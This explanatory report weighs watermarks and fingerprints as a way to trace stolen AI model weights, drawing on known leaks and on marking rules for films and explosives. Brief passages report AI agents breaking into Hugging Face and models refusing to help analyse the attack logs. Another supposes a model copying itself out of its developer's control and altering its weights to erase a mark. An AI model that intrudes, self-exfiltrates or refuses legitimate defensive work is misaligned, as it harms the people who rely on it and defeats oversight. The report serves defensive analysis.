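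### False alarms

A developer looking for stolen copies will test many innocent models, so even a small error rate matters. Suppose it scans two million public models using 100 planted texts, as in EverTracer, and an unrelated model has a 5% chance of appearing to have memorised each one. Such a model will score 5 out of 100 on average. Because a marked model scored as low as 15 after fine-tuning, the developer investigates every model that scores 15 or more.

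If the texts are independent of one another, an unrelated model reaches 15 about once in 7,400 tries. A scan of two million models should therefore produce about 270 false alarms (2,000,000 ÷ 7,400). If one of those models is a stolen copy and the scan catches it, the developer has one correct lead among about 270 false ones.

Raising the bar to 20 would cut expected false alarms to about 0.2, but the scan would miss a stolen model that scored 15. A better option is to keep the low bar and run a second, unrelated test on the few hundred models that pass it.

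A long random number in the weights produces far fewer accidental matches. With the ten 128-bit numbers from the earlier example, the expected number of accidental exact matches in two million models is about 6 in 10<sup>32</sup>. Allowing for a few damaged bits makes that number much larger, but it is still negligible. This is a strong argument for using marks that the owner reads directly from the weights when searching public collections of models.

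Researchers rarely test enough unmarked models to establish a very low error rate by experiment. The CTCC researchers fed 5,000 ordinary prompts to a marked model and never set off the mark by accident, compared with rates of 2.4% and up to 10% for two older schemes. That is a good result, but zero in 5,000 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.06%. The test also measured only how often a marked model sets off its mark in ordinary conversation, which may reveal the mark to a thief. It did not measure how often a false match would lead to an accusation against somebody who has stolen nothing.

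### False claims

Some false matches are deliberate. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could register a fingerprint designed to also match other people's models, then use it to claim a model that somebody else trained independently. In experiments on three existing tests that compare how models respond to chosen inputs, this attack made independent models look about as close to the dishonest developer's model as real copies did, or closer.

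*SELF* (2025) describes how to fool HuRef, a test that calculates a fingerprint from a model's weights and some input text. Without altering either model, the researchers chose input text that made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look like a copy of Meta's Llama 2, although the two are unrelated. Access to the weights therefore doesn't prevent a fraudulent claim of copying if the accuser can choose the inputs.

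Watermarks have a similar weakness. Someone who picks the secret key after seeing a rival's weights can search for a key that extracts any message they like from those weights. A match is therefore convincing only if the owner can prove they chose the key before seeing the rival's weights. The neutral authority in Xiong and colleagues' scheme guards against this. In their experiments, wrong keys never produced a match, even when they were almost identical to the right one.

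A developer that may want to use a mark as evidence against a cloud company could deposit a hash of the key and the register of copies with a third party before sending out the copies. That would prove that the developer didn't invent the match afterwards, but not that the cloud company lost the copy.

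## What identified the source in known leaks and copying disputes

There is no public evidence that a hidden mark identified the source in the best-known leaks of model weights. Two leaked models, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from Mistral in 2024, reportedly carried identifying marks of some kind. But Meta doesn't appear to have named a leaker, and Mistral blamed a customer's employee without explaining how it knew.

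In 2025, critics used statistics of the models' weights to argue that Huawei had built its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. In another case, Google used an outside tip and its own logs to trace a theft of AI trade secrets to its engineer Linwei Ding. The stolen material did not include model weights.

| Case | How it came to light | Was the copy marked? | What identified the source | What followed |
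|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone posted a download link on a message board | Reportedly, but perhaps not in the weights | Nothing that Meta has made public | Meta asked websites to remove copies, which kept spreading |
| Mistral, 2024 | Someone posted the files on a public site | Yes, according to Mistral's chief executive | Mistral hasn't said | Mistral confirmed the leak and apparently left the files up |
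| Pangu, 2025 | Huawei released the model itself | No known watermark | Critics alleged a match with Qwen's intrinsic fingerprint | Huawei denied the claim |
| Ding, 2022–23 | Google received a tip about a presentation in Beijing | Not applicable, because Ding took documents | Logs, camera footage and searches | A prison sentence of just under a year; Ding is appealing |

### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Soon after applications opened, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Someone also suggested an edit to Meta's project page that would add the link next to the official application form.

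Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker made a serious mistake by not removing the package's unique identifier code, which was there "specifically to track down leakers". Several days later, Meta had apparently taken no action and the download still worked.

This report is uncorroborated, and it is unclear whether the code was hidden in the weights or written in an accompanying file. Anyone who notices a code in a text file can delete it, or replace it with someone else's to frame that person. Such a code would catch only careless leakers, so even if the report is right, it provides little evidence about watermarks in weights.

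A per-copy mark could be most useful in a case like the LLaMA leak. Every approved researcher had permission to download the model, so Meta's logs would have shown the same ordinary download for the leaker as for everyone else. The leak happened on a computer that Meta didn't control. A different mark in each copy could have narrowed the list of suspects to one account.

Meta asked Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where people share models and code, to remove copies, but by then many people had the weights. Identifying the leaker could also have helped Meta decide whom to trust with its next model, Llama 2. But Meta released Llama 2 to the public in July 2023, so a mark in the leaked weights could have done little to protect it.

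### Mistral's early-access model

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, outsiders suspected that it came from Mistral because the posting gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models and the model did unusually well on tests. Some also guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a Mistral model with its weights rounded to save memory.

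Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Mensch's statement shows that Mistral said it had marked the copy, but not that each customer's copy had a different mark, that the mark was in the weights, or that anyone at Mistral read the mark. With only a few early customers, Mistral could have found the source by asking each of them, or the employee might have confessed.

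The reference to an employee suggests that Mistral had other information, because a per-copy mark would normally identify only the customer. The mark alone could have identified the employee only if Mistral had made separate copies for individual employees. More likely, Mistral identified the customer from the mark and contacted it, and the customer found the employee. That is how marks are supposed to work, but nobody has confirmed that it happened.

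It would also help to know whether Mistral could read its mark in the leaked files. The download page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, lists three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, so the weights had been rounded to fewer bits, and the smallest file was less than a fifth of the usual size. If the mark survived that rounding, it would be encouraging for developers who worry about thieves taking compressed copies.

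Other people soon converted the model back to an unrounded format, which made it easier to modify but couldn't restore the lost detail. A watermark might not have survived in every later version, but that matters less in a public leak, because the owner can usually test the first file that appeared.

Mistral didn't treat the leak as an emergency. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to remove the model. Mensch suggested an edit to the model's Hugging Face page, commenting "Might consider attribution". All three files were still there ten months later. This was a reasonable response to losing an old model, but the case can't show how a developer would use a mark after losing a model it urgently wanted to protect.

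### Pangu and Qwen

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), from a group that calls itself the Honest AGI Community, used an intrinsic fingerprint to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B openly, so the dispute was about whether Huawei had been honest about training Pangu from scratch, not about theft.

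Yoon and colleagues compared the models as follows:

1. Each layer of a language model contains four blocks of weights, called query, key, value and output, that help the model relate words to one another. For each block, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights.
2. They listed the results in order from the first layer to the last. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so this gave four lists of 48 numbers.
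3. They rescaled each list to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If two models had different numbers of layers, they stretched the shorter list to match.
4. They calculated the correlation between matching lists from the two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the numbers rose and fell in exactly the same pattern, and 0 would mean that the patterns were unrelated.

Correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query blocks, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

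Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialised parts, while Qwen2.5-14B is an ordinary model that uses all its weights every time. Yoon and colleagues think Huawei converted Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu by upcycling, which builds the specialised parts from an existing model and then continues training. They found that an earlier Qwen model, which Alibaba had openly upcycled, still closely resembled its parent. They also found similar patterns in Pangu's and Qwen2.5-14B's feed-forward blocks, another large group of weights in each layer.

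Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation in July 2025. It said it had not made the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The main reason to doubt that the correlations settle the matter is that Yoon and colleagues have little evidence about how often independently trained models match this well. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, and some of those models are related. Even if no unrelated pair scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, unrelated models could still do so about one time in 20. The experiments on openly acknowledged descendants show only that related models tend to match, which leaves open how often unrelated ones do.

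Correlations within the Qwen family also ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to natural variation among models that share training methods. Pangu's score is only slightly above the top of that range. Huawei might therefore have produced much of the similarity by borrowing Qwen's training methods, without copying any weights. But it would still have to explain why Pangu resembled one Qwen model more closely than most Qwen models resembled each other.

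The measure is also very coarse, because it reduces the about 26 million weights in a Qwen2.5-14B query block to a single number. The 48 numbers in a list aren't independent, because neighbouring layers often have similar values. Two smooth curves can have a high correlation just because both rise towards the end.

Part of Yoon and colleagues' argument is circular. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that even this much training can't erase a fingerprint. But that follows only if Pangu started out as Qwen. Pangu also uses a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, than Qwen does, which is a little surprising for a derived model. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced the affected weights with random ones.

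A determined copier could probably defeat this test easily, using the same kind of doubling and halving that some watermarks use. Doubling the value weights in one layer and halving the output weights there doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but it doubles the standard deviation of the value weights and halves that of the output weights. By using a different factor in each layer, the copier could produce almost any pattern of standard deviations. The rescaling in step 3 corrects only for a factor that is the same in every layer.

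The correlations were a good reason to investigate further, but not enough to prove that Huawei copied the model. A comparison of individual weights would be more informative, as would Huawei's records from early in Pangu's training. Developers who suspected the theft of a secret model couldn't prove it with this test alone either.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential material about chips and software from Google's network to a personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted the material into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

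Google's systems logged these uploads, but nobody at the company realised what they meant. According to trial testimony reported by The Wire China, one Google system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and another, which tracked uploads and downloads, recorded 6 million events a day. Ding's copying and pasting also removed information, such as authors' names and source folders, that Google's software used to recognise sensitive documents.

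Ding left the labels behind by copying the text. This is a practical argument for putting an identifier inside the data, as a watermark does, instead of attaching a label to it.

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed he had uploaded 66 more files. An investigator called him, and Ding said he wasn't planning to leave the company. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China during the call, while a colleague scanned his badge at Google's offices to make it look as if he were at work.

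Later that month, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup. Google suspended his access within about an hour. Its investigators then searched the logs and found the uploads going back to May 2022. Camera footage showed the colleague using Ding's badge. In January 2024 the FBI searched Ding's home and accounts and found the files.

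The logs were excellent evidence once Google had a suspect, but they had been available for 19 months before the tip gave anyone reason to examine them closely. A marked copy that appeared in public might prompt a similar search.

A watermark would not have helped in this case, even if Ding had taken weights instead of documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the secrets to anyone, so there was no copy in circulation to test. He gave himself away by promoting his experience with Google's technology to investors.

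In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

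This sentence might deter a potential thief less than the maximum of ten years for each trade-secret count would. By Lampson's reasoning, improving the chance of catching thieves deters them less when the punishment is mild.

In October 2026 the US government also sanctioned five organisations that the criminal case could not reach: Ding's Chinese company; its backer, the investment firm MiraclePlus; and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says that the sanctions forbid Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. The government must identify the foreign beneficiaries of a theft before it can sanction them, and a watermark can't identify them.

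### Incidents in 2026

Several reported incidents in 2026 resembled weight theft in some way. The October breach at Fireworks AI came closest, because it affected incomplete models. A per-copy mark might help if one of those models later appeared elsewhere.

In April, a small group reportedly got access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model partly from information leaked earlier, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Using a model without permission is different from taking its weights. If the model stayed on Anthropic's computers, there was no stolen copy to trace, and access logs would be the obvious way to identify the users.

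Anthropic also accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, as OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes. Such extraction normally means imitating a model from its answers, so the imitator never receives a mark that exists only in Claude's weights. Separately, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its Claude Code product because of a packaging error, and nobody needed a watermark to find the source.

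In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible, according to a report described by James (2026) in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Meanwhile, Hugging Face analysed its attack logs with a Chinese AI model because Anthropic's models had refused to help. The intrusion is not known to have involved theft of weights, but Hugging Face stores private models as well as public ones, and a future intruder could try to take them.

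Thieves may have taken frontier weights in 2026 without anyone finding out, or a developer may have discovered a theft and kept it quiet.

### Which thefts become known

The public learned of all four cases in the table because someone acted in public. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted files, Huawei released Pangu, and Ding gave a presentation on stage. A spy agency that takes a model for its own use has no reason to do so.

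Public leaks are easier to discover than secret thefts, so they can be badly overrepresented among known cases. Suppose there were ten thefts a year, three of which ended in a public posting, and that one in 20 of the others eventually came to light. After ten years, people would know about all 30 public leaks but only three or four of the 70 secret thefts. Public leaks would make up about 90% of known cases but only 30% of thefts. These numbers are invented, but public leaks are probably overrepresented in the real record too.

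Known thieves are also likely to be clumsier than unknown ones. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge in Ding's case described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The LLaMA leaker may have left an identifying code in the files. A developer that judged its security by how easily it could have caught these people would overestimate its chance of catching a professional.

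The bias in known leaks makes marks look more widely usable than they are, because in those cases the developer could download the leaked copy and test it. But it may also hide some successes. A developer that read a mark, traced a leak to a partner and quietly stopped sending it models would have little reason to announce this, since publicity would embarrass the partner and might help the next thief find the mark. The lack of a confirmed success is therefore only modest evidence against marks.

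The two weight leaks also started with people outside the developer who had received the model with permission. Per-copy marks suit that situation well, but RAND's higher security levels mainly concern a capable attacker who breaks into the developer's own systems and takes its best unreleased model. None of these cases provides direct evidence about whether a mark would help after such a theft.

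## How other industries put marking into security rules

Film studios have required tracing marks in digital cinemas since 2005, in the same part of their rules as encryption. An international treaty requires plastic explosives to contain a marker that helps detectors find them before they go off. Tags for tracing an explosive after it goes off are much rarer. Switzerland has required them since 1980, but the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, recommended against them in 1998, mainly because of the cost.

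Marking model weights would cost almost nothing, and developers could keep better records than Swiss explosives dealers did. But a thief can use stolen weights in private, whereas a pirated film has to reach an audience and a bomb leaves debris.

### Marks in cinema films

Digital Cinema Initiatives, a joint venture of the major Hollywood studios, writes the specification for the equipment that shows their films digitally. *DRM and movie theaters* (Bechtold, 2005) described the specification's 80-page security chapter, which covered encryption keys, lists of trusted devices and an elaborate system of watermarks, which the studios call forensic marking.

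The cinema's own equipment adds the marks:

1. The studio encrypts the film and sends it to cinemas.
2. A separate message gives a particular cinema or screen the key.
3. When the film starts, a secure unit called a media block decrypts and decompresses it.
4. The media block adds a hidden watermark to both the picture and the sound.
5. If somebody in the audience films the screen, the recording contains the watermark.

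The watermark carries at least 35 bits. Sixteen of them record the time of year to within 15 minutes. The other 19 identify the location and allow 524,288 values, more than three times the roughly 150,000 screens worldwide that Cinepedia, a guide to cinema technology, reports. All 35 bits must appear in every five minutes of the film. These requirements are far more specific than NIST's optional control for tainted data, under which each organisation decides what to embed.

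Encryption protects the film on its way to the cinema, but the audience has to see the picture, and anyone who can see it can record it. The watermark is for this last stage, which encryption can't cover.

The studios manage encryption and marking together. ISDCF's *KDM Forensic Flags*, a registry from a cinema technology forum, lists codes that switch off marking for the picture, the sound or some of the sound channels. The sender puts these codes in the same message that delivers the decryption key. Cinemas must have equipment that can add marks, but a distributor can use these codes to turn marking off for a particular film.

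In the July 2020 version of the specification, the equipment also logs events such as requests to play a film, and a mark can trace a stolen copy to a single showing, according to Piracy Monitor's *Digital Cinema Specfication v1.4 includes anti-piracy guidelines*. The mark doesn't identify the person with the camera, so someone would have to ask the cinema's staff or check its security footage.

Because the cinema adds the mark, a copy that leaks from an editing studio before release won't have one. Studios partly fill this gap by separately marking the advance copies they send out. Licensing marks for AI models have the same gap when the developer leaves its own original unmarked.

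### Using marks to repair the system

MovieLabs, a research organisation that the studios run jointly, publishes a similar specification for films that people watch at home. According to MovieLabs' *Enhanced Content Protection for Distribution*, the specification first came out in 2013, the industry has widely implemented it, and the latest version dates from August 2024. MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology* lists watermarking among its subjects, along with cryptography, tying films to particular devices, and revoking the access of devices that pirates have broken into.

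*Forensic Watermarking for UHD Video*, a set of conference slides from 2015, says that cryptography prevents piracy, watermarking deters it, and MovieLabs requires both for premium content. The mark might identify the user, the device or the device's software version, and it can include codes that still work when pirates combine several copies.

The Broadcast Bridge's *MovieLabs Updates Enhanced Content Protection Specification* explains that the requirement exists because studios can do little directly to stop pirates who point a camera at a screen or pass on a stream they received legitimately.

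Marks can also help fix a weakness. Suppose pirates discover how to extract films from one brand of television box. Next TV's *Vital Content Technology Finally Making Its Public 'Mark'* quotes a speaker who wants marks to identify "the make and model and software that was compromised". M&E Journal's *Implementation Challenges, Opportunities in Forensic Watermarking* describes the next step as revoking the compromised devices and renewing their security. The studio has already lost one film, but it can keep the next one off those boxes until the manufacturer repairs them.

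The film industry offers the best precedent for treating attribution as a security measure. It acts on the same argument that supporters of per-copy marks in AI models make, and it does so in a security document as well as in its licences.

Opponents of a marking rule can reply that the studios' security is largely copyright enforcement, meant to protect revenue from people who share or sell films, not from intelligence services. So the precedent shows that tracing marks can sensibly belong in a security specification, but not that they would help against a state.

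### Whether marks have reduced film piracy

Marks have traced some leaks. In 2004, individually marked videotapes led investigators to Carmine Caridi, an actor who voted in the Academy Awards. He had been sending advance copies to a friend, who duplicated them. The marks identified Caridi as the recipient, but investigators still had to find the friend who copied the tapes.

It is much harder to tell whether marks have reduced piracy overall, and there seems to be no good public estimate. The studios introduced cinema marks together with encryption, logs and controls on equipment, so a fall in piracy wouldn't show which measure was responsible. People could also have switched from filming in cinemas to copying streams.

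Some of the favourable accounts come from companies that sell watermarking. For example, *Major Movie Studios Specify Digital Watermarking for Digital Cinema*, published by CreativePro, is a watermarking company's 2005 announcement that the studios had adopted the technology. The studios have kept the requirement for a long time, which is somewhat better evidence that they find it useful, although they don't bear all the costs of following it.

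### Markers that help to find a bomb

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Plastic explosives were especially hard for airports to detect because they give off so little vapour. The military explosive C-4, for example, is mostly RDX, and commercial vapour detectors had essentially no chance of finding it in a suitcase.

Adding a chemical called DMNB makes C-4 about a million times easier to detect, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Capability to Detect Explosives* (1998). DMNB evaporates much more readily than RDX, the explosive in C-4, with a vapour pressure about 1.5 million times as high. It also has no known industrial use, so a detection is unlikely to be a false alarm.

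In March 1991, 39 countries signed the *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* in Montreal. It came into force in June 1998. The *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention*, from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, summarises each member country's main duty as preventing the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives on its territory. Manufacturers must mix in one of the approved chemicals during production.

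The preamble to the Montreal Convention gives preventing attacks as the reason for marking explosives. Every batch can contain the same chemical, because airport screeners need to know only that a suitcase contains explosives, not who bought them.

According to the council's own evidence, a little of the marker DMNB stays dissolved in C-4 and is difficult to remove with heat or a vacuum, though British officials told the council that bombers could easily bake such markers out. A higher concentration makes removal harder. In 2005 the treaty's members raised the minimum for DMNB from 0.1% to 1% of the explosive's weight.

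At the 1% level, the marker DMNB added about 40 cents, or roughly 2 to 4%, to the price of a pound of C-4, which cost $11 to $20. The council put the increase at 1 to 2%, which fits the 20 cents it expected the marker to cost soon.

### Tags that trace an explosive afterwards

An identification taggant is a tiny particle that survives an explosion and carries a code. The type with the longest record is made of coloured plastic layers, and the order of the colours is the code. One layer is magnetic and another glows under ultraviolet light, which helps investigators find the particles in debris.

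Switzerland made tags in explosives compulsory in 1980, after a series of terrorist attacks. When a large bomb goes off, forensic scientists vacuum the crater and sieve the debris. They pull out the magnetic particles, float the tags in a dense salt solution and read the colours under a microscope. If they find at least ten tags, they ask the manufacturer who bought that batch. Otherwise they conclude that the bomber used an untagged explosive.

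The code is much less precise than a cinema mark. At first each product needed its own code, but manufacturers often ended up with two different tags in one product, and the government dropped the requirement after two years. A manufacturer now uses one code for everything it makes in six months, or in a shorter period if production is high. The Swiss Federal Council's *SprstV* (2000), as amended up to January 2024, still requires a mark that shows an explosive's origin and period of manufacture after it explodes. It exempts explosives for the army and police from this requirement, but they must contain the treaty's detection marker where it applies.

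Gaps in the sales records made the tags less useful. The National Research Council's *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998) reports that Swiss dealers had to keep sales records for five years, but their receipts didn't include the explosive's production code. The police could therefore get a list of possible buyers but couldn't follow a batch from one buyer to the next. When the council's members visited in 1997, Swiss scientists wanted better records from distributors, new codes every three months and more particles in each explosive.

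Swiss investigators did have more success when they found tags:

| Bomb attacks in Switzerland, 1984–1994 | Cases | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags found | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| No tags found | 191 | 31 | 16% |

These figures contain an error, because they add up to 59 solved cases and the published total is 54. Even if all five extra cases are in the first row, investigators solved 37% of the cases with tags, more than twice the share without them.

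The larger problem is that the two groups of cases were different. Tagged explosives came from licensed dealers or locked stores, so the police would have had some leads even without the tags. Many of the other attacks involved fireworks or home-made mixtures, which leave fewer records. Police may also have put less effort into minor attacks, such as those on letter boxes. The tags probably helped, but these figures can't show by how much.

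The Swiss found the tags useful for recognising stolen explosives and linking attacks by the same bomber. They admitted that tags would not have helped against the foreign terrorists who had attacked the country earlier, because those groups used explosives from the countries that sponsored them. In 2006 swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest* quoted a spokesman for the Swiss federal police, who said the tags couldn't identify a culprit on their own but were an important part of the "mosaic of police work". At the time, no other country had such a law.

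### Why the council treated the two kinds differently

The National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998) concluded that tagging was technically feasible but that the United States shouldn't require it at the time, mainly because of cost. Fine tagging particles of the Swiss type added about 16 cents to each pound of explosive, which was 11% of the price of premium dynamite ($1.50 a pound) but 163% of the price of the cheapest bulk explosives (10 cents a pound).

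Americans used more than five billion pounds of commercial explosives a year. Tagging all of it would have cost around $450 million a year even with coarser particles, at 9 cents per pound of explosive, not counting new equipment and records. The council also worried that the particles might build up in the environment, contaminate mined products and react with some explosives containing TNT.

The benefits of tagging explosives were uncertain. American manufacturers already put codes on their packaging, and investigators could often use sales records to find an explosive's last legal owner. Federal agents carried out 240 such traces in 1995. Chemical analysis of the residue could also often identify the product. The council thought it reasonable to suppose that tags would deter some bombers, but knew of no evidence that they had.

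Britain had also studied tags and decided against them. Officials already knew that the Irish Republican Army was behind most bombings, and the group could get fertiliser for its bombs from many sympathisers who had bought it legally.

The council also recommended against extending detection markers beyond the treaty, so its advice was not simply a preference for prevention over tracing. Even a small dose of the marker DMNB would have added about 20% to the price of bulk explosives. Bombers could still have found or made unmarked explosives, so the police could never have treated a package without the marker as safe. The council preferred to spend money on detecting explosives that had no marker.

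So detection markers were worthwhile for a small class of expensive explosives that were otherwise very hard to find. The council thought tags might also become worthwhile for a small class. It recommended that if bombers began to use more commercial high explosives, the ones that can be set off directly with a detonator should be tagged. These made up less than 5% of production, so at 9 cents a pound the tags would have cost less than $23 million a year.

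### Which conditions hold for model weights

Per-copy marks in weights are like the Swiss tags and the cinema marks, not like DMNB. A detection marker like DMNB works because an airport can check a suitcase before it reaches the plane. The nearest equivalent in AI security is an alarm on data leaving the network. A hidden watermark wouldn't set off that alarm, because an intruder can encrypt the weights or split them into fragments before sending them out. The Montreal treaty is therefore a poor precedent for weight marking, even though it is the most widely adopted marking rule of the three.

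| | Cinema films | Detection markers | Identification tags | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the marked item surface? | Yes, if pirates share the film | Only at a checkpoint | Yes, in the debris | Only if the thief releases it, sells it or gets caught |
| How hard is the mark to remove? | Designed to survive filming from a screen | Disputed; harder at higher doses | Takes significant time and resources | Largely untested when the owner has the weights |
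| What does each mark cost? | Little, once a cinema has the equipment | About 40 cents per pound of C-4 | 9 to 16 cents per pound | Almost nothing |
| Do records connect it to a holder? | Yes, to a screen and a time | Not needed | In Switzerland, only to a list of possible buyers | Yes, if the developer keeps a register of copies |

Marking weights avoids the council's main objection to tags, which was cost, because computing a mark costs very little compared with the model itself. It also carries no risk of contaminating a mine.

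Record-keeping is also easier for model weights. Each number in a developer's register belongs to a single copy, whereas a Swiss code covered six months of a factory's production, which went to many buyers. Brown and colleagues' 128-bit message can also hold more detail than the 35 bits in a film.

The cinema system does have the advantage of creating a new mark at each showing, so a pirated copy reveals when the leak happened. A mark in weights normally reveals only when the developer made the copy, which could be months before the theft. A developer could narrow down the time of a theft by regularly giving servers freshly marked copies, but each new copy would need its own entry in the register.

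Removal is harder to compare. A film pirate and a weight thief both have to remove the mark without damaging what they stole. But a bomber who sieves marker particles out of dynamite risks an explosion, while a weight thief can experiment on copies of the weights for as long as they like. Without the owner's key, though, the thief usually can't tell whether the mark is gone. Good results with films or explosives are still weak evidence of how long a mark in weights would last.

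The comparison is weakest on whether investigators can examine what was stolen. Pirates who distribute a film also expose it to the studio, and a bomb leaves debris that police can collect. But if a government uses a stolen model in private, the owner may see only its effects, such as a better cyberattack or a faster research programme, and nobody can detect a watermark in the weights from those effects.

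Marking films and explosives is therefore a reasonable model for cases where an employee posts weights online or a gang sells copies. It is a poor model for theft by a spy, because the stolen copy may have an intact mark that nobody ever gets to read. The Swiss tags were limited for a different reason: they worked only on explosives from the legal trade, and the debris from the foreign terrorists' bombs contained no tags.

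Britain's reason for rejecting tags applies less well to model weights. British police already knew who the bombers were, so learning which farmer had bought the fertiliser wouldn't have helped much. A developer that knew which country had its model would still need to find the leak. The American reason, that existing records already served much of the same purpose, applies more directly to a developer with good access logs.

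Studios and developers both have some power over the companies that hold their copies, because those companies want the next release. This gives the companies a reason to cooperate after a watermark match. A studio, for example, can refuse to send keys to equipment that pirates have broken into, and new films come out often enough that a refusal hurts the company.

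## What a marking requirement would say and whom it would affect

A marking rule would help most with copies that a developer gives to customers, cloud companies and testers, and least with an unreleased model that a state intelligence service steals and keeps to itself. Basing the rule on who holds copies therefore makes more sense than tying it to a security level.

A standard could treat marking in four main ways. It could leave marking out, list it as an optional measure under incident response, require it from SL3 upwards, or require it only for copies that outsiders hold, whatever the developer's level. The reason to start at SL3 is that it is the first level at which RAND expects a developer to withstand disloyal employees.

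### What a mark could change for each attacker

An amateur who got hold of the weights would probably post them or boast about them, and might never think to look for a watermark. The developer could read the mark easily but would learn little from it, because amateurs get in through elementary mistakes, such as an unprotected server, that a competent investigator can usually find without it. A company whose weights an amateur can steal needs encryption and access controls before it needs watermarks.

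Criminal groups want money, so they have to show the weights to somebody. A gang might sell the file, sell access to the model or threaten to publish it. To make that threat believable, it might send the developer a sample of the weights. The sample might not include a mark placed in only one layer, but if the developer had repeated the mark in every layer, even a small sample could show which site had been robbed, possibly before the model became public and while the intruder was still in the network.

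RAND puts insiders in the same group as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. Marks also work differently against a customer's employees than against the developer's own. A customer's employee usually has access to one copy, and the developer can't inspect the customer's logs, so a mark may be the only independent evidence of where a stolen copy came from. The developer's own employee may know how the marking works, choose whose copy to steal, or have access to the register. Marks are useful against such an employee only if other people control the keys and records. RAND advises developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or have studied the system for longer than its designers did.

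State intelligence services are the hardest case. RAND says that the leading ones can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. If a service uses a stolen model in its own buildings, the developer has nothing to test unless the service itself suffers a leak or a friendly intelligence agency finds the copy on a foreign server. In the second case, the mark would probably be intact, because the thief had no reason to remove it. But the agency would have to let somebody test the file, perhaps without saying where it came from.

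Thiergart and colleagues add another kind of insider, an AI model that copies itself out of the developer's control. If engineers later got hold of the escaped weights, they could use a mark to identify which running copy had escaped. But a model that can copy its own weights might also be able to alter them, and nobody appears to have tested a mark against that.

The strongest models are now often unreleased, which weakens the case for marks in two ways. Fewer outsiders hold copies, so there are fewer suspects for a mark to tell apart. A thief also has more reason to keep quiet, because no outsider could have a legitimate copy, and offering the model to anyone would reveal the theft. By staying quiet, the thief keeps both the model and access to the developer's systems. The exceptions are unreleased models that the developer lends to outside testers or runs in a cloud company's data centres.

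### What a mark is worth

The value of a mark after a theft is roughly

*V* = *s* × *r* × *n* × *B*

Here *s* is the chance that the stolen copy surfaces somewhere the developer can test it, *r* is the chance that the mark is then readable, *n* is the chance that the mark narrows down the source further than the logs already do, and *B* is the benefit of knowing. Each chance is conditional on the previous steps having succeeded.

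The table compares a theft in which a customer's employee posts the model publicly with one in which a state service steals it and tells nobody. Every input is an assumption, chosen to show how the formula works.

| | Public leak by a customer's employee | Secret theft by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Copy surfaces (*s*) | 95% | 2% |
| Mark is readable (*r*) | 80% | 90% |
| Mark narrows the source (*n*) | 70% | 50% |
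| All three happen | 53% | 0.9% |
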